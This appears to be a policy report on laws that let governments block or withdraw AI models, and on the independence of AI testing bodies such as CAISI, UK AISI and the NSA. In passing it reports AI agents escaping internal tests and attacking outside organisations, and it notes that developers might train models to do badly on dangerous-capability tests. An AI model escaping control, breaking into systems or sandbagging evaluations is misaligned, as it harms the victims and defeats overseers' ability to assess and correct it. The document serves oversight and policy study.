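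During the shutdown, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. If it can identify foreign users this way, it could obey a similar later order by cutting off only them. The ban would then disrupt American customers such as Legion much less, and the government would face less pressure at home to lift it.

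## Laws that let a government block or withdraw a model

The US Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline using export law, which Congress hadn't written for chatbots. The European Union and China have laws that let officials take an AI model off the market. American lawmakers have proposed several, and Britain has nothing comparable. The laws and proposals differ in what officials must establish first, how quickly they can act and whether their powers cover unreleased models.

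### The EU procedure

The EU AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for large-scale dangers, reduce them, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. A full enforcement case has four stages.

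1. Request for information. The Commission can ask a developer for its documentation and anything else it needs to judge compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*.
2. Evaluation. The AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The European Commission's *Article 92* gives two grounds: the developer's information was insufficient to judge compliance, or the office wants to investigate a systemic risk.
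3. Measures. The Commission can ask the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case, as the European Commission's *Article 93* explains.
4. Fine. A developer that breaks the rules, withholds information, refuses access or ignores a requested measure risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. These limits are in the European Commission's *Article 101*.

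The Commission doesn't have to go through every stage. It can hold an informal "structured dialogue" with the developer before making a request, and many cases will probably end there.

The access rules go much further than anything CAISI or UK AISI can demand. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators can ask for the model's weights, its source code and the machines that run it, and for as much access as the developer's own staff have. They can also make the developer switch off logging that would show what they tested, because the developer could use those logs to prepare for the next round. The Commission must consider any contract an outside expert had with a developer in the previous 12 months, and the developer can object to the choice of expert.

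Under the same regulation, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also make a "prima facie" finding that the developer broke the Act, meaning that the evidence points that way at first sight. A developer might challenge this power, since the Act only mentions requesting measures and the Commission wrote the regulation that lets it order them.

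Developers also have considerable rights. Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The developer can then see the documents behind the findings, though normally only its outside lawyers and experts see them unredacted. For a withdrawal or recall, Article 94 of the *EU AI Act* applies the safeguards of an older product safety regulation. Officials must state their grounds and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. In an emergency they can act first, but must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards.

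The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A developer can also ask the EU courts to annul a decision to withdraw a model, but the decision normally stays in force while the courts consider the case.

Three percent of a year's turnover is about 11 days' revenue. A developer that expects a delay to cost more than that might ignore a request and pay the fine, although the Commission could then issue an interim order. The maximum fine is based on the previous year's turnover, so a company whose sales have tripled since then risks less than four days of its current revenue.

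### What the AI Office has done since August

The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* dates the procedural rules to 10 August, so the office had its powers for eight days before it had detailed rules for using them.

The office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, but accounts differ on the day. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler is more likely to have seen the requests, because he is a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the office.

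Developers of the most advanced models received questions about security, testing by outside experts, and monitoring of models already on the market. More than 30 companies received different questions because they hadn't published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the office, Mondaq reports.

Since then, the Commission has focused on the summer's breakouts, in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic models got into three outside organisations. In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control, and mentioned recall as an option in extreme cases. The Commission was also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German technology site Heise. The European Commission says it held a special meeting of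 its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, on 9 October to discuss models escaping control. The panel can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, which is one way to start an evaluation.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Portuguese journalists in Lisbon that the AI Office had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. The office asked how many incidents there had been, which took place in Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. All the companies had answered the August requests, and the office was still analysing the replies. Virkkunen said a formal investigation was possible.

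According to Virkkunen, the August questions were general and went to all the leading developers, and the specific questions about incidents came only in November. An earlier report, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), had made the process look further along by describing the Commission in mid-October as already investigating both companies over the hacks. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays Euronews' account that the office sent its requests after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

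The Commission therefore took 96 days after getting its powers to ask two companies how many times their agents had escaped. Part of the delay is understandable. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that the companies were already talking to officials and had told the Commission about the July incidents before the public heard of them. But ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen said Brussels had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

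Staffing probably slows enforcement too. Before the powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission then added 38 people to monitor AI companies and opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. These staff must also handle copyright summaries, deepfakes and dozens of smaller developers.

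There is no public sign that, by early December, the Commission had formally evaluated a model, asked a developer to withdraw or recall one, or imposed a fine under these rules.

### Whether the EU can reach a model in the laboratory

The summer's incidents happened during internal tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such tests. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Read literally, the definition leaves out an unreleased model even if it breaks out of a test and attacks a company in Paris.

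The exception covers only the time before a model reaches the market, so it fits badly if a company is testing a model that it already sells in Europe. The Commission can also point to its guidance on internal use, under which a developer may count as putting a model on the market when it builds the model into a system that it puts into service. Purely internal processes are exempt, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says this exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The guidance would help the Commission with a powerful model that writes a company's code every day, but much less with one that exists only in a test.

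The guidance relies on a recital, a passage that explains a law's purpose and helps judges interpret it but doesn't create duties by itself. A court would probably give more weight to the definition. The Commission could still use its powers indirectly. If a company's agents keep escaping from tests, officials can ask whether the same company has adequate security for the models it does sell.

The rules on training are lighter. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass the threshold for systemic risk, which can happen during training, but the developer doesn't need permission to continue training.

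### China's approval system

In China, a company needs official clearance before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, that covers almost any public chatbot. The main rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued in July 2023.

The developer first assesses its own service and sends the results to the local office of the CAC, along with descriptions of its training data, its list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Local officials try out the model and pass the application to the national office. If that office accepts it, the service gets a filing number and can launch. The Chinese term means "filing for the record", but the filing works as a licence because a developer can't legally open its service without a number. The measures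 set no deadline for officials to decide.

Under technical requirements from 2024, the developer needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks for the assessment. The model has to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The second limit is sensible because a model that refused everything would otherwise pass. A similar national standard took effect in November 2025.

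The first group of risks on China's list is political and includes content that undermines state power or harms the country's image. Others include discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of privacy. The assessment focuses far less on dangerous capabilities such as hacking. A government-backed framework from September 2025 discusses these, including the possibility of losing control of AI, but it isn't binding. A model could therefore pass the review by handling questions about Tiananmen Square as the government wants, and still be very good at breaking into networks.

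The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had accepted 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025. After a service launches, officials can inspect it and demand explanations of its data and algorithms. They can issue a warning and order changes, and if the company refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. They can also have foreign services blocked. Regulators use these powers regularly. In the first stage of a campaign that began in April 2025, they acted against more than 3,500 apps, mini-programs and AI agents, many of them much smaller products than a frontier model.

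The measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train a powerful model and use it internally without this clearance. Once it launches a public service, rules on the legality of its training data also apply, which gives officials authority over that part of training.

The CAC, which grants clearance, has ties to both the ruling party and investment in the industry. It shares its staff and leadership with the office of a Communist Party commission. It and the finance ministry set up an internet investment fund that part-owns a company holding 1 percent of a subsidiary of ByteDance, which makes the chatbot Doubao. The stake came with a board seat, which went to a CAC official. Two of the other agencies behind the 2023 measures, the science ministry and the state planning commission,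 help plan and fund AI development.

In principle, a company in China can ask for an administrative review of a suspension or go to court. But Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, and a developer that wants its next model cleared has little reason to sue the regulator. Chinese officials have authority that voluntary testing does not provide, but there is hardly any independent review of how they use it.

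### Britain's missing statute

UK AISI has no statutory power to stop a model. If it found before a launch that a model could shut down the National Grid, it could warn the developer, ministers and the intelligence agencies, but it couldn't order the developer to wait.

The government said in the King's Speech of July 2024 that it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models. The institute still works without such a law. In March 2025, Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, reintroduced his own bill to create an AI authority, but bills like his rarely pass without the government's support.

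Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, can ask a court to block an online service that breaks the Online Safety Act. But that law mainly covers illegal material and the protection of children, so it would be poorly suited to restricting a model that is dangerous because it writes effective malware.

### American proposals to halt models

No comparable federal law is in force either. In September 2025, Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a testing programme in the Energy Department. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations would have to take part and hand over the weights, code and training data if asked. Anyone who deployed such a model without meeting these duties would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

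The ban depends on whether the developer cooperates, though, and the bill as introduced doesn't set a standard that models must meet. A developer that supplied everything and then received an alarming report could apparently release its model anyway. The department would have to start the programme within 90 days of the bill becoming law, but it would have no deadline for finishing an individual test. If officials decided that a developer hadn't fully taken part until its model had been tested, a backlog would block releases without anyone having decided to block them. Within 360 days the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, so the bill's sponsors seem to have intended the programme partly as a way to learn how a proper veto should work.

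A 2026 bill proposed by Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would require AI companies to report incidents and faults to the government and set up a formal procedure for handling them, ranging from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown, according to the Hungarian news site Mandiner. Lieu pointed to Fable and Mythos, and said the Commerce Department had awkwardly fallen back on an export law to keep them from the public. His point about the law is a good one, but a shutdown plan is an external check only if an official can make the company use it. A company that writes its own plan may require a shutdown only in extreme cases.

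California came closest to passing a law of this kind. In 2024 its legislature approved SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. Before training such a model, developers would have needed a way to shut it down completely. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, if there was an "unreasonable risk" of it causing or enabling mass casualties or comparable damage. The state's attorney general could have sued for penalties and a court order to stop violations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, largely because it singled out big, expensive models regardless of how they were used.

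SB 53, the narrower law that Newsom signed a year later, created the state's incident-reporting rules and requires large developers to publish safety plans. As enacted, it doesn't let officials stop a model. California's recommendations of 18 November 2026 don't change that, because they have no legal force until the state adopts them.

| | Hawley-Blumenthal bill (2025) | Lieu bill (2026) | California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) |
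|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Deployment without taking part in testing | An incident or fault | An unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| Who decides | Energy Department | Unclear | The developer first, then a court |
| Deadline | 90 days to start the programme, none for each test | Unclear | Before training, use or release |
| Penalty | At least $1 million a day | Unclear | Partly based on the cost of training |
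| Review | Ordinary court challenge | Unclear | The court case itself |

Of the laws and bills described here, only SB 1047 would clearly have covered all three stages of a model's life.

| Law or bill | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developer must notify, but needs no approval | Disputed | Officials can restrict, withdraw or recall |
| China's measures | Rules on data, if a public service follows | Exempt | Clearance first, suspension later |
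| UK | No power | No power | No power |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Officials can demand records | Not covered | Banned unless the developer takes part |
| Lieu bill | Unclear | Possibly, after an incident | Possibly, after an incident |
| SB 1047 | Shutdown capability required | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Banned if the risk is unreasonable |

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill defines deployment as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, so a company could run an extremely capable model for its own engineers for a year without triggering the bill's ban.

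### After the November elections

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says the Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. If every Democrat backed a bill, it would need only four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so 11 Republicans in the Senate and 40 in the House would have to join every Democrat.

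Wiblin favours slowing AI development but thinks a strong law is unlikely without another shocking incident. He thinks smaller measures are more likely, such as mandatory incident reports to Congress and possibly "kill switches". Lawmakers could put some of these into the annual defence bill, which is hard for a president to veto.

Neither the Hawley-Blumenthal bill nor Lieu's has become law. Both expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The elections have therefore improved the chances of a future bill more than those of either current one.

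### The argument over a government veto

Supporters of a veto mainly argue that some harm cannot be undone. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and if any model helps someone release a pathogen, withdrawing it won't help people who are already ill. A developer also keeps most of the profit from an early launch while other people bear most of the risk, so it will tend to launch sooner than those people would want.

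This argument is strongest for open-weight models and for dangers that appear quickly. It's weaker for a closed model with modest risks, because officials can learn from how people use it and still act later.

Opponents reply that officials will often be wrong. Suppose that one in 50 frontier models is truly dangerous, and that a test catches 90 percent of dangerous models but also flags 10 percent of safe ones. These numbers are invented. Out of 50 models, the test would on average flag:

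0.9 dangerous models + 4.9 safe models = 5.8 models

So about 84 percent of the blocked models would be safe. Blocking would still be worthwhile if one dangerous release did more than about 5.4 times as much harm as wrongly delaying a safe model (4.9 ÷ 0.9). A possible pandemic is clearly above that threshold when the delay is a month, but slightly more convincing phishing emails may not be. A veto is therefore easiest to defend if it is limited to a few extreme dangers and officials have to lift it quickly once a better test clears the model.

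Drug regulators have both approved harmful drugs and delayed useful ones. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. But American patients waited years longer than Europeans for some beta blockers, which treat heart disease. Regulators tend to be too cautious because the victims of a bad approval are much easier to identify than the people an earlier approval would have saved. An AI regulator would face the same pressure, and delaying a model can also lead to deaths if hospitals or cyber defenders would have used it.

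Government abuse is a realistic worry. China's regulators already use approval to control political speech, and two American courts disagreed in 2026 about whether the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its views. A president with a clear power to block models could favour the companies that please him. But a government without such a law may use a different one, as the Commerce Department did in June, which leaves the company with fewer safeguards. A statute with a published test, a hearing and a quick appeal would give officials more formal power than they have now, but make it harder to use that power to retaliate against a company.

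Opponents also warn that a veto will push development abroad. A recall under the EU Act removes a model only from the European market. A criminal elsewhere could still use it to attack a hospital in Lyon, whose own security staff would have lost access to it. An American veto would reach further because most of the leading developers are American. But UK AISI found that Chinese open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, so blocking an American model would give defenders several months at best before anyone could download something similar. The gap could grow if Chinese developers learn partly from American models, as Anthropic says they do. A few months are still useful if defenders use them to fix software, so the risk of development moving abroad is a better argument for international agreement than against a veto.

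### Why a vague trigger weakens both cases

The EU law is detailed on procedure but vague about what justifies a recall. The Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". For restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, the strongest measures it can request, the law adds no condition beyond the general one that the measure be "necessary and appropriate".

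If the law uses a phrase like that, a developer doesn't know what to test for before it spends hundreds of millions on a training run, and it can't easily show afterwards that officials treated it worse than a competitor.

Vague laws also hurt people who want dangerous models stopped. Officials who aren't sure a court will uphold their decision may wait for more evidence, and a company with good lawyers can argue for months about whether the law applies. The AI Office already faces that argument over models that escaped from tests. In the meantime the model stays available, which defeats the purpose of a law meant to prevent irreversible harm.

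Proposals to pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, have the same problem. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether such a ban would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. He is sceptical of new regulation in general and thinks an AI catastrophe unlikely, but supporters of a pause also need to answer his question. A ban covering every coding agent would stop ordinary software work at every AI company, while a company could avoid a ban on systems that work with no human involvement by having one engineer approve each step.

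A threshold based on computing power is clear, but it measures the size of a training run, and smaller models can become dangerous as methods improve. It works better for deciding which models officials examine than which they block or withdraw. Lawmakers could base that second decision on a test result, such as a model taking over a defended test network in at least half of 20 runs with its public safeguards on. Developers could run a similar test themselves, and a judge could check whether officials had followed the rule. The test would go out of date quickly, and developers might train their models to do badly on it, so an agency would have to revise it often and keep some of the tasks secret.

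## Whether a funder or promoter can also be an independent monitor

If a law lets officials block a model because of a test result, the agency that runs the test becomes very powerful, so its other interests matter. An agency that funds a project has usually told its legislature that the project is worth the money. An agency that uses a model every day may lose it if a test goes badly. An agency that tests at a developer's invitation may be lenient to keep its access. Officials in these positions can protect a project without lying, by picking an easier test, giving the developer another week or leaving a doubt out of the summary.

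Capture by industry means that an agency comes to serve the companies it should oversee. This can happen without corruption, because officials learn much of what they know from those companies and may hope to work for them later. Political direction is a separate problem, in which elected leaders or their appointees steer what an agency does or finds. Some direction is legitimate, since voters choose leaders to decide which risks a country should accept, but leaders shouldn't decide what a test found. Fixing one problem can worsen the other, because a minister who takes close control of a testing agency may limit companies' influence over it and then suppress an awkward result.

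### The Atomic Energy Commission

The best-known precedent is the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). It already ran the country's nuclear weapons programme when Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954. The new law required the AEC both to promote civilian nuclear power and to protect the public from its hazards.

The two tasks clashed within two years. In 1956 a group of companies wanted to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC's safety advisers wrote that nobody knew enough to be sure it could run there without endangering the public. The AEC, which was eager for private companies to build reactors, issued a construction permit anyway and tried to keep the advisers' letter confidential. Congress responded in 1957 by making such advice public. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the reactor's coolant and some of the fuel melted.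 Nobody was hurt, so the accident doesn't prove that the permit was a mistake, but the AEC had treated a safety warning mainly as bad publicity.

The AEC officials who promoted nuclear power also controlled the money for safety research. Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development, put a new type of reactor ahead of safety work on the ordinary ones that utilities were buying. Small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971 suggested that emergency cooling water might not reach an overheating core. At public hearings the AEC held from January 1972, engineers from its own laboratories testified that they doubted the official safety assumptions, and some complained of pressure to keep quiet. The AEC tightened its cooling rules at the end of 1973.

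Congress abolished the AEC in October 1974. From January 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed and inspected civilian plants, while a separate agency, later absorbed into the Energy Department, took over research and weapons. NRC officials could now order a plant to close without hurting a programme that their own agency had to defend in Congress. The NRC also got its own budget for safety research.

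Splitting the AEC didn't change people's habits, because much of the NRC's staff came from the old agency. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional attitude survived at the NRC. The split also left the government's weapons plants under the oversight of the agency that ran them. In 1989 the FBI raided Rocky Flats, a plutonium plant near Denver, and the contractor later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. The split didn't keep politicians out either. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to license reactors faster, and the next month he dismissed one of its commissioners without giving a reason.

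Splitting up an AI agency would probably achieve less than splitting up the Atomic Energy Commission did. In 1954 the government's laboratories knew more about reactors than the utilities did, so the new regulator inherited expertise. Most AI expertise is in the companies, so a new agency with no promotional duties would still have to get its knowledge from them.

### CAISSI's two jobs and small budget

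CAISI has a double task similar to the AEC's. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reorganised it in June 2025, he wanted it to evaluate AI models and also to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) adds that the centre was meant to secure American dominance of international AI standards. If the centre found a serious flaw in an American model, the EU AI Office could cite that finding as a reason to restrict the model in Europe. The centre would then have helped bring about the kind of foreign regulation it is supposed to resist. This tension is older than the Trump administration, since NIST has long been part of a department whose purpose is to help American business.

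The conflict of interest would get worse if the government became a shareholder. In June 2026 Trump was considering government stakes in AI companies, according to Reuters' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026). The government had taken a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel the year before. Suppose it owned 5 percent of a developer worth $1 trillion, and a bad test result cut the share price by a tenth. The government would lose $5 billion on paper, 500 times what it spends on CAISI in a year.

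ABC News puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, which implies roughly $80 million for the British institute. CAISI may receive less, because Congress gave it "up to" $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ's *fy26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. If each technical employee costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, the full amount covers 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. A centre this small has to rely on the industry it examines for tests, computing and explanations, so a lack of money can lead to capture even if everyone involved is honest.

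Congress has considered giving the centre more money. In June 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to make the centre permanent and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that insufficient. He proposed $100 million, which would exceed the budget of its British counterpart, and an end to a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. He then withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). OpenAI has also asked for more money and support for the centre. This is a little awkward because the centre tests OpenAI's models, but a company that wanted weak testing would be unlikely to ask for the centre to get more money.

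### Who runs CAISSI

The centre has gone through directors quickly. Its first, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025 after a year, according to CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role*. In April 2026 the administration pushed out Collin Burns after four days, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had realised Burns used to work for Anthropic.

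His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The administration gave no reason, but a department official said Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, and the centre still had no permanent director in November.

Burns's removal looks more like political direction than a defence against capture. He lost the director's job over ties to Anthropic while the administration was in the middle of a fight with the company, and the same administration had let technology investors run its AI policy. His successors must have understood that ties to a disfavoured company could get them removed too. A tester who recently worked for any developer may think like its staff, and may still have friends or shares there. A rule against hiring all such people would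 have been fairer than removing one director, though it would also have excluded many of the people who know how to test a frontier model.

The centre's reported link to the White House began earlier than the November reports suggest. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that about six months before October, Lutnick had invited the White House officials Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department for the plan to move the centre's senior staff closer to Kratsios and Cairncross. Unnamed sources described the later request for informal reporting, and the White House didn't answer questions about it.

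Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. There's no public evidence that it has done so, but this is hard to check because the centre has halted publication. Testers could also face the opposite pressure. Cairncross's office asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and a tester who reports to him might feel pressure to find a model dangerous after he has already restricted it.

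Supporters of the arrangement say that closeness to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Britain's experience partly supports this view. The task force that became UK AISI started in 2023 with £100 million, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister. Without that backing, a small team of scientists would probably have found it harder to get meetings with the heads of AI companies, and testing isn't much use if nobody in power reads the results.

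CAISSI has gained less so far. In July, about three months after Lutnick's invitation, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities. The White House named the Commerce Department as a participant but not CAISSI, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. The centre's allocation was still $10 million in November. In any case, a monitor can have influence without the government controlling its findings. The director could brief the White House every week and still have the right to sign and publish an evaluation without White House approval.

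### The NSA's interest in hacking

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA director has a leading role in setting the threshold for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside this process has the expertise and position to catch a mistake. The director must consult three officials, but they work for the same president.

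The NSA's job also includes breaking into foreign computers. It might set the threshold low to get an early look at more models, or avoid asking a developer to remove a skill that the agency's own hackers find useful. If a model finds a flaw in widely used software during the government's 30 days, the NSA has to choose between getting the flaw fixed and keeping it for spying.

The NSA has faced the choice between using a software flaw and reporting it before. According to press reports, it used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before telling the company in early 2017. Microsoft released a fix in March, but someone published the NSA's stolen tool for exploiting the flaw in April. In May, the WannaCry attack used the tool against computers without the fix and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts.

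An earlier case also involved NIST, CAISI's parent agency. In 2006 NIST approved a method of generating random numbers for encryption that the NSA had promoted. Cryptographers warned the next year that it could contain a back door. In 2013 leaked documents suggested that the NSA had inserted one, and NIST told people to stop using the method. NIST had relied on the NSA for expertise, and an AI tester with 40 staff might similarly rely on outside experts.

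That December, a review group appointed by President Obama recommended a division like the AEC's, which would have made the NSA's defensive arm a separate agency. The NSA instead merged its offensive and defensive directorates in 2016.

There is still a good case for using the NSA. It knows what skilled attackers can do, has secure computers, and defends military networks that a dangerous model could threaten. A secret threshold also stops developers from training models to score just below it. A wrong decision does limited damage as long as developers are free to ignore it, but that freedom looks less secure now that a Commerce official has suggested using export controls against companies that don't follow the path set out in the order.

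### UK AISI's need for consent

UK AISI has the money that CAISSI lacks, but developers can still refuse it access. Its parent department also has other dealings with developers, such as a 2025 memorandum with OpenAI that covers possible investment in British data centres and the use of AI in public services. A minister who wants a company to invest in data centres may not welcome a damaging report on that company.

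The institute's published work is fairly good evidence against capture. Its reports on GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5 embarrassed companies it depends on, and no developer is publicly known to have cut off its access in response. A developer that did so would attract suspicion and lose free advice on jailbreaks. But outsiders can't see what the institute left out or softened before publication, or whether a developer has quietly given it less time with the next model.

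Political direction is easier to see. The institute's shift towards security in 2025 was a public decision about priorities, and Parliament could question it. That is much less worrying than a private instruction about a result would be.

### What the proposed remedies would fix and break

Each of the main proposals removes one conflict of interest and creates or leaves another.

| Remedy | Conflict it removes | Conflict it creates |
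|---|---|---|
| Federally funded research centres | Assessors don't need developers' money | They need contracts from the agencies whose standards they assess |
| A self-regulatory body like the one for US brokers | Agencies that buy or promote AI no longer run the tests | Companies help to write the rules they must follow |
| Hassabis's expert board | Company representatives don't judge their own models | Industry pays for the board, and its experts may want jobs there |
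| Fixed terms and budgets | Leaders can't easily punish a finding with dismissal or cuts | A bad director is harder to remove |
| Oversight by a legislature | The president doesn't control the questions | The majority party does |
| Court review | Judges need nothing from either side | They may defer to an agency that controls the evidence |

Federally funded research centres are private or university-run organisations that work mainly for government sponsors. Their agreements restrict outside work, and they already have secure buildings and cleared staff. The Federation of American Scientists wants them to assess the government's standards. It counts their existing relationships with the agencies in the order as an advantage, but those relationships are also the main weakness. One of the four centres it suggests is a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. The NSA sponsors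 that centre, so the centre would be checking the standards of the agency that pays for it. A centre with a different sponsor would be a better choice.

Hatheway goes further and proposes a network of university and nonprofit institutes funded by both public money and philanthropy. No single funder could then threaten all of them, though the institutes would still need developers to give them access.

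The model for a self-regulatory body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join it and pay its fees, and it can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves its rules and hears appeals. In July 2026 the Bloomberg reporters Eastland and Cook described a plan for a similar AI regulator under the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the plan, under which Wall Street and the AI companies would help set the regulator's standards. The plan left open how the regulator would be funded and what tests it would run. The White House Accord, which came two months later, did not create such a body.

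FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single firm can do it much harm by complaining about fees. If six AI companies split a $100 million budget equally, each would pay about $17 million. They could easily afford that, but the budget would shrink by a sixth if one of them left, so membership and fees would have to be compulsory. Rules written with the largest companies may also suit them better than a start-up or an open-model developer.

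Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, had held senior positions at FINRA's predecessor, an industry self-regulator that failed to catch him. The SEC, a government agency, also failed to catch him despite detailed warnings from an outside analyst, so moving oversight from industry to government wouldn't have been enough.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own version that same week. Independent technical experts would review models within a standards body that the federal government oversees, and industry would pay for staff and computing. The experts would develop tests for cyber and biological dangers with government agencies and national laboratories. Eastland and Cook report that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the proposal. They all run companies that the body would monitor. They also had reason to want something more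 predictable than the June interventions, so their support doesn't make it a bad idea. But to be independent, the board would need a say in its own appointments, and its members would need to stay out of the industry for a few years after they leave. The body would also do much of what CAISSI is already supposed to do, and might take the few staff CAISSI has.

Fixed terms and budgets are meant to protect a tester from political punishment. Obernolte's bill would make CAISSI harder to abolish, but Congress would still have to approve its funding each year. Even a stronger law can fail against a determined president. The head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics was serving a four-year term when Trump dismissed her in August 2025, hours after a weak jobs report. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the central bank, outside the annual budget, but in February 2025 its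 acting director declined to ask for the next payment.

Legislatures can investigate without the president's permission, but they need people who understand the answers. Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment until a new majority defunded it in 1995. A bipartisan House bill of 29 October 2026 would revive it under a board of lawmakers from both parties. The office would answer requests for help within 14 days and publish its completed assessments, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office*. It would also report each year on how it divided its work between the parties. This is a sensible design, though a later majority could defund the office again.

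Another bill, introduced on 18 November, would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents and the part AI played in them. Members would have to follow conflict-of-interest rules but couldn't punish anyone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. The lack of penalties may help, because companies tend to talk more freely to an investigator who can't fine them. The bigger problem is that the board would sit inside CISA, which helps to run the access process under Executive Order 14409, so it could end up investigating its own agency's work. Congress took the board that investigates plane crashes out of the Transportation Department in 1974 to avoid this kind of conflict. A previous cyber review board also belonged to the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, and the department dismissed its members in January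 2025 while they were investigating a major Chinese hacking campaign.

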